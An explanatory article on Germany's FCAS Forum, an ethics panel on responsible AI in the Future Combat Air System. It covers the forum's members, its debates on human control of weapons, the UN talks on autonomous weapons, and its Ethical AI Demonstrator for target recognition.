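# The FCAS Forum and the Responsible Use of AI in Europe's Future Combat Air System

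## What the FCAS Forum is and who belongs to it

The FCAS Forum is a German panel of engineers, officials, researchers and theologians, plus one novelist. Its task was to work out what responsible use of artificial intelligence (AI) would mean in the Future Combat Air System (FCAS), a European air combat system then in early planning. Airbus and Fraunhofer FKIE founded the forum in 2019. Airbus is the aerospace group in charge of the German part of the programme, and Fraunhofer FKIE is a research institute in Bonn that works on information processing for the armed forces. The forum's German name is AG Technikverantwortung, roughly "working group on responsibility for technology". In *Future Combat Air System* (2020), Airbus described the forum's job as defining and proposing ethical and legal "guard rails" for the programme. Nearly all the evidence about the forum comes from the agendas,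 attendance lists, minutes and papers on its own website. Most of the outside reporting dates from the public launch in May 2020.

France and Germany started FCAS in 2017, and Spain joined in 2019. Keisinger and Koch, who organise the forum for Airbus and Fraunhofer respectively, described a system that from 2040 would work alongside the Eurofighter and the French Rafale and later replace them. At its centre was a crewed combat aircraft, the New Generation Fighter. Uncrewed aircraft called remote carriers would fly with it to scout, jam or carry weapons. A secure network called the combat cloud would share data and tasks among these aircraft, older aircraft and other forces. AI would help to merge large amounts of sensor data into one picture and propose what to do. In June 2026 the German and French leaders gave up the joint fighter, according to Rinke's *Germany and France drop joint fighter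 jet project* (2026), but the combat cloud and other parts may continue under the FCAS name.

Airbus Defence and Space and the Fraunhofer-Gesellschaft, which founded the FCAS Forum as an ethics panel for the weapons programme, both had interests of their own in it. Their heads explained their reasons in the Forum's *Interview with Prof. Reimund Neugebauer, President of the Fraunhofer-Gesellschaft, and Dirk Hoke*. Hoke, then chief executive of Airbus Defence and Space, argued that a project with a development time of around twenty years would be hard to carry through without public debate, especially at the taxpayer's expense. He added that FCAS would pay for itself only with export sales, so everyone involved had to know the requirements from the outset. Neugebauer hoped that proof of responsible AI in a weapons programme would help to sell AI in civilian markets, and he mentioned that Fraunhofer's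 defence institutes had joined the FCAS industrial consortium the year before.

Osborne's *Autonomous Technology Prompts Ethics Considerations For German FCAS* also pointed to a specifically German reason, the country's long wariness of military force. FKIE had already met that wariness in debates about armed drones, where, according to Koch and Grohs's *„Ethics-by-design“ für FCAS*, it had informally represented the defence ministry since 2014.

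### The terms of the debate

Much of the forum's discussion was about how much control a person has over an automated decision. With a human *in* the loop, a person decides and acts. For example, a remote carrier that spots a missile launcher sends the picture to the pilot and waits. With a human *on* the loop, the system decides and acts while a person monitors it and can intervene, so the remote carrier will fire unless the pilot stops it. With a human *out of* the loop, nobody can intervene.

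Usage inside the forum is looser. In the FCAS Forum's *Protocol of the working-group on the responsible use of technologies* (2020), Thomas Grohs, Airbus' chief architect for FCAS, uses "human in the loop" whenever the operator keeps "ultimate control and responsibility" and digital tools only support the decision. A pilot who holds only a veto might also claim ultimate control, so the phrase in the minutes does not always exclude what stricter usage would call a human on the loop.

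*Meaningful human control* is the demand that people keep enough understanding, time and power over a weapon to be responsible for its use. It has no agreed legal definition. Koch seems not to like the term much. In *If you do without superior technologies, you forgo the ability to act*, a 2024 interview in Ethics and Armed Forces, he remarked that one can interpret it as flexibly as any legal term. The FCAS Forum's *FCAS AG Technical Responsibility, Minutes of the Meeting* (2021) describe it more practically. Control becomes possible, in their reading, when the system gathers and processes data early enough to give the operator lead time and the information to decide.

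A *lethal autonomous weapon system* selects and attacks targets without further human action. States dispute the exact definition, and the proposed versions differ widely. According to the interviewer from Ethics and Armed Forces who spoke to Koch, the International Committee of the Red Cross's test is whether the weapon selects and engages targets without human intervention. Germany and France used a much narrower category in a joint paper to the United Nations talks in June 2021, which the FCAS Forum (2021) discussed at its autumn meeting. They proposed that states renounce weapons "operating completely outside a human chain of command and control", and that all other weapons with autonomous features meet a set of conditions. An air defence battery that fires by itself once a commander has switched it on is autonomous by the Red Cross test, but the Franco-German proposal would presumably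 permit it, subject to the conditions.

The *targeting cycle* is the sequence of steps by which a military force attacks a target: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. The force notices a possible target, establishes where it is, follows it, chooses a weapon and obtains approval, strikes, and checks the result. AI can be used at any of these steps, and which one matters a good deal, because software that picks out trucks in an aerial photograph raises different questions from software that releases a missile at them. *Rules of engagement* are a force's orders on when, how and against whom it may use violence, within international law.

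### From a conference in 2019 to the last published minutes

Koch and Grohs trace the forum to a January 2019 event on AI and the military that involved the Foreign Office, the defence ministry and the Heinrich Böll Foundation, the political foundation close to the Greens. Under the same date, their timeline lists a proposal by FKIE to write "ethically aligned engineering" into the national master plan for FCAS and one by Airbus to form a joint working group. A keynote at a conference on uncrewed systems introduced the idea to a defence audience that June.

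The group first met on 26 September 2019 in Bad Aibling, Bavaria. The attendance list in the FCAS Forum's *Topics & Protocols* (2023) has twenty-one names. Grohs explained the system, and Colonel Jörg Rauber of the defence ministry described what the customer needed. Three talks followed, on Europe's place in the world, international law and the ethical limits of new technology. Yvonne Hofstetter, a lawyer, software entrepreneur and author, was scheduled to present the idea for the group with Koch and Keisinger, but her name is not on any later list. According to Koch and Grohs, the participants settled on transparency and a focus on engineering. They met again online in April 2020 and chose to focus next on technical standards and certification. The website does not list this second meeting.

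The forum launched publicly on 14 May 2020 with a press release, a website and an hour-long online discussion. The speakers included General Gerald Funke, then the defence ministry's head of FCAS, and Rüdiger Bohn, the government's deputy commissioner for disarmament. Janes (2020) reported that the panel had seventeen experts and would last as long as the programme.

On 1 and 2 October 2020 the forum held a dinner and a full day of talks in Berlin, on subjects including the threats of 2040, Christian ideas of conscience and a method for building values into machines. Participants asked for more discussion time and narrower agendas. The forum's minutes record the reply that this had been a constitutive meeting and that later ones should have a central theme.

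On 30 April 2021 the forum's members met online for three hours to discuss a white paper by Airbus engineers and a first sketch of a demonstrator, a simulation meant to let people try out military AI. In Berlin on 1 October 2021 they discussed the demonstrator and the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, and welcomed the first Spanish participant, Colonel Luis Villar of the Spanish defence ministry. By the next meeting, on 28 October 2022, Russia had launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The FCAS Forum's *AG Technical Responsibility Meeting Protocol* (2022) opens with the war and then turns to whether engineers can translate the rules of international humanitarian law into AI.

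A workshop on applied ethics followed in January 2023 at the Evangelical Church's office in Berlin, and the forum met in Berlin again on 31 March 2023. The FCAS Forum's *FCAS AG Technical Responsibility Minutes of the meeting* (2023) cover threat scenarios from Ben Hodges, a former commander of the US Army in Europe, the state of the demonstrator, and IEEE 7000, an engineering standard for turning stakeholders' values into system requirements. The day ended with the presentation of an anthology on AI in the German armed forces, to which many participants had contributed.

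The founders planned two meetings a year. The forum met twice in both 2020 and 2021, then once in both 2022 and 2023. No record of a later meeting or joint publication was found. Koch still spoke of the group in the present tense in the 2024 interview with Ethics and Armed Forces and described current work on dilemmas in the "decide" and "act" phases of a mission.

### Members and guests

In May 2026, the FCAS Forum's home page, *The responsible use of new technologies in a Future Combat Air System*, listed sixteen people as the experts panel. Their posts in the table come mainly from the longer biographies in the forum's *Experts panel*.

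| Group | Members |
|---|---|
| Airbus | Bruno Fichefeux, head of FCAS; Thomas Grohs, chief architect of FCAS; Florian Keisinger, campaign manager for FCAS |
| Research institutes | Wolfgang Koch, chief scientist at Fraunhofer FKIE; Carl Wrede, head of strategy at an institute of the German Aerospace Center; Johannes Winter, chief strategy officer at the AI research centre L3S |
| Foreign Office | Isabel Sarasin, conventional arms control |
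| Think tanks and foundations | Ulrike Franke, European Council on Foreign Relations; Christian Mölling, German Council on Foreign Relations; Anja Dahlmann, Berlin office of Hamburg's Institute for Peace Research and Security Policy; Christina Krause, Konrad Adenauer Foundation |
| Universities | Frank Sauer, Bundeswehr University Munich; Charlotte Fischer, ETH Zurich |
| Theologians | Ellen Ueberschär; Hartwig von Schubert, a former military chaplain, now at a defence think tank |
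| Writer | Nora Bossong, novelist |

Some of these positions are out of date. Fischer's biography, for instance, still describes her as a doctoral student, while the March 2023 attendance list describes her as a senior researcher with a doctorate. The page is better evidence of whom the organisers last counted as members than of who is active now.

Membership has changed little. Eighteen people signed *Ethics of defence*, the FCAS Forum's joint newspaper article of November 2020, and the Forum's home page still listed fourteen of them in 2026. Funke, John Reyels of the Foreign Office, the arms control researcher Ulrich Kühn and Nils Wörmer of the Konrad Adenauer Foundation were no longer listed. Sarasin and Krause were new, and each came from an institution whose previous member had just left.

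Funke's departure left the list of sixteen without anyone from the defence ministry, which was to be the German customer for the aircraft. In August 2026, the FCAS Forum's experts page still listed Brigadier General Markus Schetilin separately, below the members' biographies, as FCAS project leader, with Rauber as a further participating expert. Schetilin's predecessor, Leitges, had called the ministry "an equal partner in the debate" in *Statement German MoD*, but it is unclear whether the organisers regard the ministry's participants as members.

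Funke, a general in a ministry post, has been the only member from the armed forces. General Ansgar Rieks, deputy chief of the air force, attended three meetings and wrote a newspaper article with Bossong and Koch on a European approach to military AI, but he was on neither list. Neither list included anyone from a French or Spanish ministry, air force or research institute, although the founders had announced at the launch that they would widen the panel to the partner countries.

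The attendance lists mix members with guests, which can easily make the forum look larger and grander than it is. Thirty people were on the list for October 2020, but only sixteen of them signed the joint article the next month. The others included Bruno Kahl, president of the Federal Intelligence Service, and Franz-Josef Overbeck, the Catholic military bishop, who both gave talks. Thomas Silberhorn, a member of parliament and state secretary in the defence ministry, spoke at the dinner. The organisers announced that several members of parliament would attend in March 2023, but did not name them. Some guests came regularly. The international lawyer Helmut Aust attended five of the six listed meetings, and the Federal Intelligence Service had someone at all six.

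### How the forum works

The founders chose the members. Hoke said in the FCAS Forum's interview that Airbus first wanted people who could lay the groundwork for FCAS and "ultimately make decisions", and then experts from foundations, universities and think tanks. Members are unpaid and, in the founders' words, answer only to their conscience. Koch and Keisinger open the meetings and present the agenda, and the Heinrich Böll Foundation describes Koch as co-chair. Airbus calls the panel independent, although one of the two works for the company and helps to steer the panel.

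After a meeting, the organisers send the minutes to all participants for comment and approval, then publish them. The minutes usually name the presenters, but remarks from the discussion mostly appear without a name ("it is argued", "it is replied"). This may have made it easier for officials to talk, but readers often cannot tell whether an objection came from a peace researcher or an Airbus engineer, or whether anyone else in the room agreed. An argument in the minutes is therefore not evidence of a common position. The joint article of 2020 is the clearest example of a text the members signed as a group.

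The forum has no formal power over the programme. The FCAS Forum's article states the aim of providing the developers with ethical requirements and a process for implementing them. The founding documents do not oblige Airbus, the ministry or the partner states to adopt such requirements or to reply to them. Leitges had the modest hope of early "hints to the technical development process". The forum could still influence the programme through the people who attended. Grohs, who was responsible for the architecture at Airbus, and successive heads of FCAS at the defence ministry came to the meetings and could take proposals that persuaded them back to their own work.

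## What the forum said about human control of weapons

In November 2020, a month after their meeting in Berlin, the forum's members signed a joint article in which they took automation as given. They wrote that without a high level of automation, a European air combat system would be "ineffective, and thus pointless", because future opponents will act faster and situations will be harder to read. They asked how an automated decision can remain a human one, which role a person must irrevocably keep, and how engineers can guarantee that role.

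The article contains no answers to these questions. Its case for automation is based on fast opponents and the volume of data, which are a good reason to let software sort sensor readings but a weaker reason to let it release a missile. The members did not separate these two tasks, and perhaps they could not have agreed on a text that did. The signatories included arms control researchers, a general and Airbus' chief architect for FCAS, and the speakers in October had disagreed about where the limits should be.

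### The October 2020 debate

Thomas Grohs, the architect, organised his talk around a common military model of decision-making: observe, orient, decide, act. He argued that software could help a great deal with the first two steps by building a picture of the situation and adapting the mission to it. He was more cautious about the third step, deciding. According to the FCAS Forum's minutes, he said that no ethical guideline yet existed for how far a system may take decisions away from the operator, and he suggested building in interruption points where someone has to challenge a decision. The operator would keep ultimate control, and the system would decide only at the "lowest possible" level.

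Presumably a remote carrier could then choose its own route around a storm but not its own target. The boundary is harder to draw in practice, because a program that decides where to point a camera also influences which targets the pilot sees. Grohs also wanted faster decisions, and every interruption point adds delay.

Franz-Josef Overbeck, the Catholic military bishop, feared that the human decision-maker could disappear behind an autonomous system, and that emotional distance would make this worse. If full autonomy were ever possible, he argued, nobody would feel responsible, because responsibility would not be clearly assigned to anyone. According to the minutes, he said that killing a human being is "never legitimate", and especially not when nobody can answer for it. He therefore saw the person's place in the chain of decisions as a personal question as well as an organisational one.

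Naming a responsible commander in advance can meet the legal part of this objection. Participants took a similar position a year later, when the FCAS Forum's minutes recorded that accountability cannot pass to a machine and stays with states and individuals. But Overbeck was also talking about conscience. A commander who approved a mission in the morning may be liable for a death in the afternoon without ever having thought about the person who died. Assigning legal responsibility is not simple either. *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a report by Amoroso, forum member Frank Sauer and colleagues, treats the "many hands" involved in such a weapon and the weapon's unpredictability as obstacles to accountability.

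Wolfgang Koch of Fraunhofer FKIE agreed with Overbeck that only free beings can bear responsibility, and concluded that engineers must make responsibility a design principle. (Koch and Keisinger used the phrase as the title of a Wehrtechnik article, included in the FCAS Forum's *Articles & Interviews*.) Some attacks, such as those by autonomous weapons, often leave no time for a manual response, so Koch did not conclude that a person must approve every shot. In his view, engineers have to make high automation justifiable and work out which tasks a machine may take over. He distinguished autonomous weapons used against machines from those used against people.

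Deep learning software learns patterns from large numbers of examples. He also said that it can identify an object but can't explain the identification, so nobody should certify it or use it for selecting and attacking targets "just like that".

Koch's distinction between machines and people works well for a swarm of incoming drones but less well for much of what FCAS was supposed to do. In a December 2021 essay for the Heinrich Böll Foundation, Koch named destroying enemy air defences with remote carriers as one of the planned missions, and air defence vehicles usually have crews.

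The discussion after his talk turned to whether FCAS should include autonomous weapons as a defence against other autonomous weapons. Some participants, whom the minutes do not name, opposed broad bans. They argued that a military has to understand a threat to control it, and that banning whole technologies would hinder this. They also argued that mines are autonomous weapons too, and that the ethics depends on how they are used. Mines are an awkward example for their case, since Germany, France and Spain have all renounced anti-personnel mines by treaty, largely because these mines cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians.

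Someone asked whether full autonomy could still be ethical in such a defence. The reply was that an assistance system must always consider context and should only help a person understand the situation faster and better. This does not really answer the question, which was about weapons that have to fire before a person has understood the situation.

### From full control to "cardinal design points"

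In May 2020, the forum's new website carried a much stricter statement. Defense Mirror's *Franco German FCAS Sets Up Expert Commission For Responsible Use of Technologies* reported it as saying that FCAS would be "under the full control of a responsible human operator at all times", whatever the circumstances. That same month, Aviation Today (2020) described the aim as "meaningful, human control of FCAS functions", which is a looser standard.

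*The Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in FCAS*, a white paper that Airbus engineers wrote for the forum, loosened the requirement for human control further. It concluded that FCAS needs "cardinal design points" at which a person has meaningful control, whether in the loop or only on it. Azzano, Boria and their seven co-authors, including Florian Keisinger, who organises the forum for Airbus, expected the trade-off between human intervention and operational efficiency to become one of the forum's key topics.

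The white paper leaves out two things that were in the launch statement. The first is the requirement that a person approve an attack. If the pilot is busy, confused or out of contact, an attack that needs the pilot's approval (human in the loop) does not happen, but one that the pilot can only stop (human on the loop) goes ahead. If an enemy jams the data link, the pilot can no longer intervene, so by the engineers' definitions the human is out of the loop. Engineers could program the aircraft to hold fire whenever the link fails, but then an enemy could prevent it from firing by jamming the link. Azzano and colleagues knew of the problem, and their list of roles and control concepts still to define includes weapon release, the loss of a data link and unexpected targets.

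The phrase "at all times" is also lost. If control applies only at certain design points, the system runs by itself between them, within limits set earlier. Whoever picks the points therefore decides how much control the operator has, and the published version of the paper does not say where the points are.

Nobody could have kept the launch promise literally, because a pilot cannot supervise every calculation in a network of aircraft. In October 2021, participants agreed that operators cannot fully oversee all AI processes during a mission. Azzano and colleagues called for a conservative attitude to autonomy in weapons and proposed limits in space and time that commanders could adjust to each mission and its rules of engagement. They expected individual functions to become more autonomous "almost inevitably", but thought Europe could still keep the overall system under an informed and accountable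 operator.

Koch went further in his essay for the Heinrich Böll Foundation, calling official wording that demands a human in the loop and immediate operator intervention "at all times" misleading because he considers responsibility more fundamental. He wrote that fully automated weapons on uncrewed aircraft "may well be justifiable, even necessary in certain situations", if engineers design them properly. He also reported a basic consensus in Germany that the final decision to use armed force belongs to a human.

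These two statements are consistent only if the final decision can come well before the shot, for example when a commander approves a mission with a fixed area and type of target. This is a defensible idea of control, and armed forces already use it for missiles that find their own way to a target. But readers of the launch statement would hardly have guessed that the founders meant this.

### Does Patriot answer the worry?

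In 2022 and 2023 participants cited Patriot, an American ground-based air defence system, as evidence that a weapon can be highly automated and still be under human control. Patriot, which the German armed forces also operate, tracks aircraft and missiles and can engage them largely automatically. According to the FCAS Forum's minutes of October 2022, it has had automation for thirty years without significant issues, and people perform its critical functions. The minutes of March 2023 repeat the example almost word for word ("without raising any significant questions").

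This is wrong about Patriot's record. During the 2003 Iraq war, American Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 after mistaking them for missiles, killing three airmen. The Patriot crew that fired on the Tornado relied on the system's false classification. A person performed the critical function but did not prevent the shootdown, because that person had little time and no better information than the system provided.

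Patriot would be a poor guide to FCAS even if its record were perfect. A Patriot battery defends a known location against things that fly towards it, while a remote carrier would search for targets in enemy territory, possibly out of contact, and some of what it found on the ground would be civilian. Patriot is relevant to Koch's problem of attacks that are too fast for a manual response, and it shows that armed forces have accepted automated responses to such attacks for decades. It has little bearing on the worry about an uncrewed aircraft that searches for targets and attacks unless someone objects.

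The participants seem to have noticed some of this. They next asked what people should take over in FCAS, and answered that it depends on the context. In 2022 they planned to look at how Patriot's crews and software work together, but the minutes of the next meeting contain no findings.

In March 2023, someone pointed out that humans in the loop can also make mistakes and asked who would then be responsible. The reply was that there would be investigations, better exercises and new doctrine, and that responsible systems are possible as long as there is "the will to endure unavoidable errors". Armed forces already deal with accidents in much the same way. The reply leaves open whether a person who had seconds to veto a machine's choice should be blamed for it.

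### The United Nations talks

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a United Nations treaty whose members decide by consensus. The Franco-German paper of June 2021 would ban fully autonomous lethal weapons and allow others under certain conditions. The French defence ethics committee had recommended the same distinction that April. According to the FCAS Forum's minutes, the paper's conditions were compliance with international law, human responsibility and accountability at all times, "appropriate/sufficient human control", and safeguards against risks.

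Almost everything the forum discussed would have fallen under the conditions rather than the ban. Even a remote carrier that picks its own targets operates inside a chain of command if an officer sent it out with orders. The proposed ban would have required the two countries to give up very little, since few armies want a weapon that no commander directs. What the conditions require depends mainly on the meaning of "appropriate" and "sufficient", which the participants did not settle in October 2021. They found it encouraging that states agreed on a human role in the decision to use lethal force. They also noted that not every action requires direct interaction between human and machine.

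Five years later there was still no treaty and no binding definition, according to *Menschliche Kontrolle beim Einsatz letaler autonomer Waffensysteme* (Deutscher Bundestag, 2026), a paper by the German parliament's research service. The two-part approach remains, but the paper's version, which relies on the Red Cross and Human Rights Watch, has a much wider ban, covering unpredictable weapons and those that target people directly. Other autonomous weapons would face limits on their targets, area, duration and scale of use. The paper's criteria for effective control include that the operator understands the system and has a real chance to intervene. The research service treats lost data links and swarms as special cases, and both were part of the plans for remote carriers.

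A group of government experts agreed on a report in September 2026 as the basis for a review conference that November. The United States and Russia had pushed for weaker wording. According to *Maschine am Abzug* (Rohrbach, 2026), the last round removed references to ethical standards and human rights, as well as the requirement that a person check targets generated by AI. That requirement matters most for a system like FCAS, whose planners wanted AI to find and identify targets for the pilot.

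The conference ended on 21 November. Løvold (2026) writes in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that a clear majority had supported negotiations on a binding protocol by 2028. He works for Lex International, which campaigns for such rules. On his account, Russia rejected the word "negotiate" in the final hours, and a reference to "prohibitions and restrictions" was also removed. States agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", which means any single state can still block a result. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) likewise reported a deadline of 2028 and no commitment to binding rules. The United Nations' disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement", though she conceded that one could see the glass as half empty.

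### Germany drops the human in the loop

Germany has since set out its own position, which is closer to Koch's essay than to the 2020 launch statement. A defence ministry concept on AI took effect in April 2026, and the ministry published a version of it in August. Fersen (2026) quotes its central passage in *Deutschland lässt sich die Tür bei letalen autonomen Waffensystemen offen*, a critical commentary. Under the concept, human control is not the same as human interaction, and not every use of a weapon requires interaction. The degree of human involvement required depends on the context and can be lower in air combat or at sea than in a city. The forum's founders were referring to air combat when they promised full control at all times.

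Under the concept, people exercise control by understanding how the system works, validating its rules, reviewing the weapon's legality, and setting the mission's objective, target types, duration and area. Fersen objects that people who set these limits decide about categories of targets, and no longer about the individual the system finds. Overbeck has the same worry, and the concept does not remove it. A supporter could reply that if the limits are tight enough, such as enemy missiles over open sea for twenty minutes, a later decision would add very little. That seems right for missiles over the sea, but it is much less convincing for vehicles on a road.

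Germany supports a binding protocol in the UN talks but wants a narrow ban. According to Fersen, the government told parliament in April 2026 that it would prohibit only fully autonomous systems beyond human control. A footnote in the ministry's concept defines these as weapons primarily intended to use lethal force against people alone, which perceive, decide, act and learn without any human influence. Fersen asks which existing or planned device would meet all these conditions at once, and it is hard to think of one. *Autonome Waffen* (Eckert 2026) reported in September that Germany was also pressing other states for more leeway. *Die Grenzen der Automatisierung im Krieg* (Marxsen 2026), written during the review conference, argued that relevant human control still needs a more precise definition and that Germany should push hard for international regulation.

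The forum's members have taken part in this debate to different degrees. Anja Dahlmann studies the UN negotiations, and Ulrike Franke published an interview with General Funke on the responsible use of AI in FCAS. Sauer has been the most direct. In July 2026, he and Vanessa Vohs, a colleague at the Bundeswehr University Munich, welcomed the ministry's concept as up to date in an article. According to Fersen, the article's title begins "Bye bye, human in the loop".

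There is a practical case for their view. According to a chapter published by the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, the lack of a clear and current German position makes it harder to set standards with allies and to develop, test and certify systems such as FCAS. The ministry has now provided one. Christoph Marischka of the Informationsstelle Militarisierung, an organisation critical of the military, replied to Sauer and Vohs in August that the concept contains no guard rails or clear restrictions. He added that such wording is very rare in the literature and that in German it comes almost entirely from one of the two authors now praising it.

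## How the forum tried to turn ethics into engineering requirements

The FCAS Forum's founders had promised guard rails, but engineers cannot build "meaningful human control" from the phrase alone. Someone has to turn it into requirements they can build and test, for example that a display must show which parts of an image led the software to report a missile launcher. The forum called this work ethics by design. Its members and the engineers around it tried a questionnaire first and then a simulator, using target recognition as the test case for both.

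### The white paper and its 131 questions

The white paper by Azzano and colleagues, which the forum discussed in April 2021, began when nine Airbus employees got together on their own initiative. They chose eight uses of AI in FCAS. Five bear directly on a mission: planning and replanning it, detecting and identifying targets, assembling a picture of the tactical situation, steering swarms of aircraft, and assessing threats and aiming weapons. They considered the other three "relatively uncritical" from an ethical point of view: detecting cyber attacks, training operators, and reducing costs over the system's life.

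Training seems out of place among the harmless uses. When participants later worried that operators would misread the software's output, one answer was better training, and a simulator that teaches operators to trust a detector too much will affect whom they attack. Azzano and colleagues partly concede this when they write that the uses are too interrelated for a strict black-and-white division.

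The forum examined the uses of AI in FCAS with ALTAI, the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI, a set of questions that developers answer about their own system. An expert group of 52 people, one of them from Airbus, had drawn it up for the European Commission. The version that the white paper cites has 131 questions in seven categories: human oversight, technical robustness, privacy, transparency, diversity and fairness, social and environmental well-being, and accountability. *The Responsible Use of AI in FCAS* (2021), the FCAS Forum's slides for the April meeting, gives examples of the questions, such as whether independent third parties can audit the system and whether the developers keep checking that users understand its decisions.

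The paper applied two of the seven categories, transparency and accountability, to one of the eight uses, target recognition. It reported that around 90% of the questions were "totally applicable". Its comments and recommendations on each question are not in the short version that the forum published.

The paper's summary describes this as "full applicability of ALTAI", which is much too strong. Eight uses and seven categories make fifty-six combinations, and the paper checks only two. It leaves human oversight for later, although it calls meaningful human control the most crucial factor in the debate so far. It also postpones technical robustness, the category that would cover whether the detector works. The April slides more accurately describe ALTAI as "partially applied".

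Even a complete check would have shown only that the questions apply to a weapon, not that a developer would have good answers to them.

The FCAS Forum's minutes record a more basic objection from one speaker at the April meeting. ALTAI, the speaker said, is so general that it fits Facebook as well as a self-driving car, and nobody can derive ethics by design from it. The proposed remedy was to study individual uses in detail with the people concerned, including the pilots. The forum would then give the engineers clear ethical design requirements in a kind of "ethics roadmap". Participants also suggested a separate questionnaire for FCAS.

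Yvonne Hofstetter, who took part in the forum's founding meeting, later made a similar complaint in *Wie KI Innere Führung lernt* (2022). She argued that buyers should be able to take robustness, safety and transparency for granted in any software, and that these qualities fall well short of values such as human dignity.

The objection is mostly right but goes slightly too far. If Airbus had to answer yes to ALTAI's question about independent audits, its engineers would face a real design requirement to store what the sensors recorded, what the software reported and which button the operator pressed. However, ALTAI is voluntary, and a developer can also answer no.

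### The Ethical AI Demonstrator

In the second half of the same meeting, Airbus, Fraunhofer FKIE and DMI Solutions, a Munich software company, outlined a detailed use case that became the Ethical AI Demonstrator. In the scenario, an uncrewed aircraft flies ahead of the main force and films the ground. Software searches the video for the SA-22, a truck-mounted Russian air defence system with twelve missiles and two double-barrelled guns. The software marks possible SA-22s on a screen, and a person decides what to do about each one.

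The SA-22 is a good choice because it is hard to recognise. From the air it resembles a four-axle construction truck, and a crew can cover the launcher with a tarpaulin. The United Arab Emirates mounts the system on German-made military trucks. Hesitating is also dangerous, because the SA-22 can fire four to six seconds after acquiring a target.

In April, the FCAS Forum's *FCAS Ethical AI Demonstrator* (2021) showed a first mock-up with three buttons for the operator: Engage, Ignore and Review. A second slide deck with the same title, from October (2021), replaced them with Confirm, Reject and Investigate. The minutes do not explain the change, which meant that the operator no longer decided whether to attack, only whether the software had identified the vehicle correctly. This is an easier question, and it leaves the decision to attack outside the simulation.

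In August 2021, between the two meetings, Fraunhofer FKIE's *Explainable AI* (2021) announced that Airbus had hired the institute and DMI Solutions to develop the demonstrator jointly with the forum. Former fighter pilots would take part. Fraunhofer FKIE's *How to implement ethical and legal principles for AI in defence* gave the goal as laying the foundations for the "future certification, admission and ethical approval of FCAS", with first results by the end of the year. Fraunhofer FKIE was therefore both Airbus' contractor for the demonstrator and its partner in running the forum that discussed the result.

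The timeline by Koch and Grohs lists version 1.0 for October 2022 and version 2.0 for March 2023.

*FCAS Ethical AI Demonstrator* (Osswald, Bartolosch and colleagues, 2023) gives the most detailed technical description of the demonstrator. Its video is synthetic and comes from an Airbus pilot training system. An Airbus program detects and classifies the vehicles in the video. The demonstrator's developers received this program as a black box, so they could not inspect it to see why it had picked out a truck. They added LIME, a method that explains such a program from the outside. LIME makes many altered copies of an image, for instance with patches covered up, and records how the program's answer changes. It then fits a simple model to the results and colours the areas that most affected the answer. The operator sees this heatmap next to the video.

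A heatmap can show that a detector is relying on the wrong feature, such as the road rather than the truck. It is much less useful for confirming that the detector is relying on the right one, because a crane folded on the back of a construction truck might light up in the same place as a launcher. The slides from April 2021 already included the question of whether the features that weigh most in the result actually cause it. *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (Burkart, Kuwertz-Wolf and colleagues, 2025), from another Fraunhofer institute, concludes that well-designed assistance with explanations can help users substantially and fit ethical principles. That seems plausible, but an operator also needs time to look at the explanation.

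### Thirty seconds or three

The first sketch gave the operator 30 seconds to decide. Someone objected in April 2021 that this was very unrealistic in an aeroplane, where a pilot usually has 3 to 5 seconds. A pilot also has to consider many more things than the sketch included, and these can change within a fraction of a second. The minutes do not name the speaker, but the FCAS Forum's attendance list for that day includes a pilot and the deputy chief of the air force.

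Other participants replied that FCAS should give people more time by collecting data earlier and relieving pilots of most of the flying. The developers also changed the user's job. *Elements of an Ethical AI Demonstrator for Responsibly Designing Defence Systems* (Koch, 2022) describes the user as a "virtual payload operator" who looks after the sensors of a remote carrier. This operator could plausibly have more than five seconds. But in the October 2021 slides, the operator's task is to assess as many vehicles as possible before the enemy shoots the aircraft down, so the operator still has to hurry.

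Koch wanted the operator to be able to enlarge the image, see which sensor's data had been decisive, and check the rules of engagement. Nobody can do all this in three seconds. If the pilot has only that long, the explanations may mostly serve training and the investigation afterwards, and the confirmation will be close to a reflex.

According to the FCAS Forum's minutes of October 2021, the German Air Force considered it "hopeless" to recognise the target in this scenario without AI. That is a strong argument for using the software, but also a reason to doubt that the operator's confirmation is an independent check. A person who could not have found the SA-22 alone will often have little basis for overruling the program. Enlarged images and signals from other sensors could help, and the participants wanted both.

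### What a percentage permits

In the October 2021 mock-up, each marked truck is labelled with a percentage between 62% and 83%. Participants disagreed about what an operator may do with such a number. One argued on legal grounds that rules of engagement will never set a clear percentage at which a target counts as confirmed, so the person who acts has to be sure and bears the legal responsibility. Another replied from an operator's point of view that people always decide on probabilities, with or without AI, because of fog, stress and haste. Someone else warned that 80% sounds high to some observers and low to others.

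Both sides assumed that the score is the probability that the label is correct. But a score of 83% does not guarantee that 83 out of 100 trucks with that label and score are SA-22s. Even when a detector has performed well in tests, an operator who does not know how common the target is can misjudge its results.

Suppose, as an invented example, that 1 truck in 20 is an SA-22, and that the detector finds 90% of the SA-22s and wrongly flags 5% of the other trucks. Among 2,000 trucks, it would flag 90 of the 100 SA-22s and 95 of the 1,900 others. Of the 185 flagged trucks, about 49% would be SA-22s. An operator who confirmed them all would be wrong slightly more often than right, and ten SA-22s would remain unflagged.

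If half the trucks in the area were SA-22s, a flag from the same detector would be right about 95% of the time. An operator therefore needs to know roughly how much ordinary traffic there is, and ethics by design ought to produce requirements such as estimating and displaying this. The participants came close to proposing this when they asked for in-depth training on what the percentages mean and for the AI's confidence to be consistent with reality.

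Koch tried to connect the numbers with the law by separating rules that engineers can translate into software from rules that they cannot. He drew on comments by the lawyer Tassilo Singer, who spoke to the forum later in 2022. The ban on attacking civilians could become a minimum probability that the target is a combatant, below which the system may not attack automatically. Koch noted that military reporting already uses "likely" to mean 30% to 90% and "probable" to mean anything above that. Engineers have no such way to translate proportionality, which requires someone to weigh civilian harm against military advantage.

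Koch also saw that setting a threshold might imply that attacking two civilians in 100 attacks is acceptable. Soldiers make mistakes like this without AI too, but the law requires them to avoid each one, whereas with a threshold somebody has approved a certain number of such mistakes in advance.

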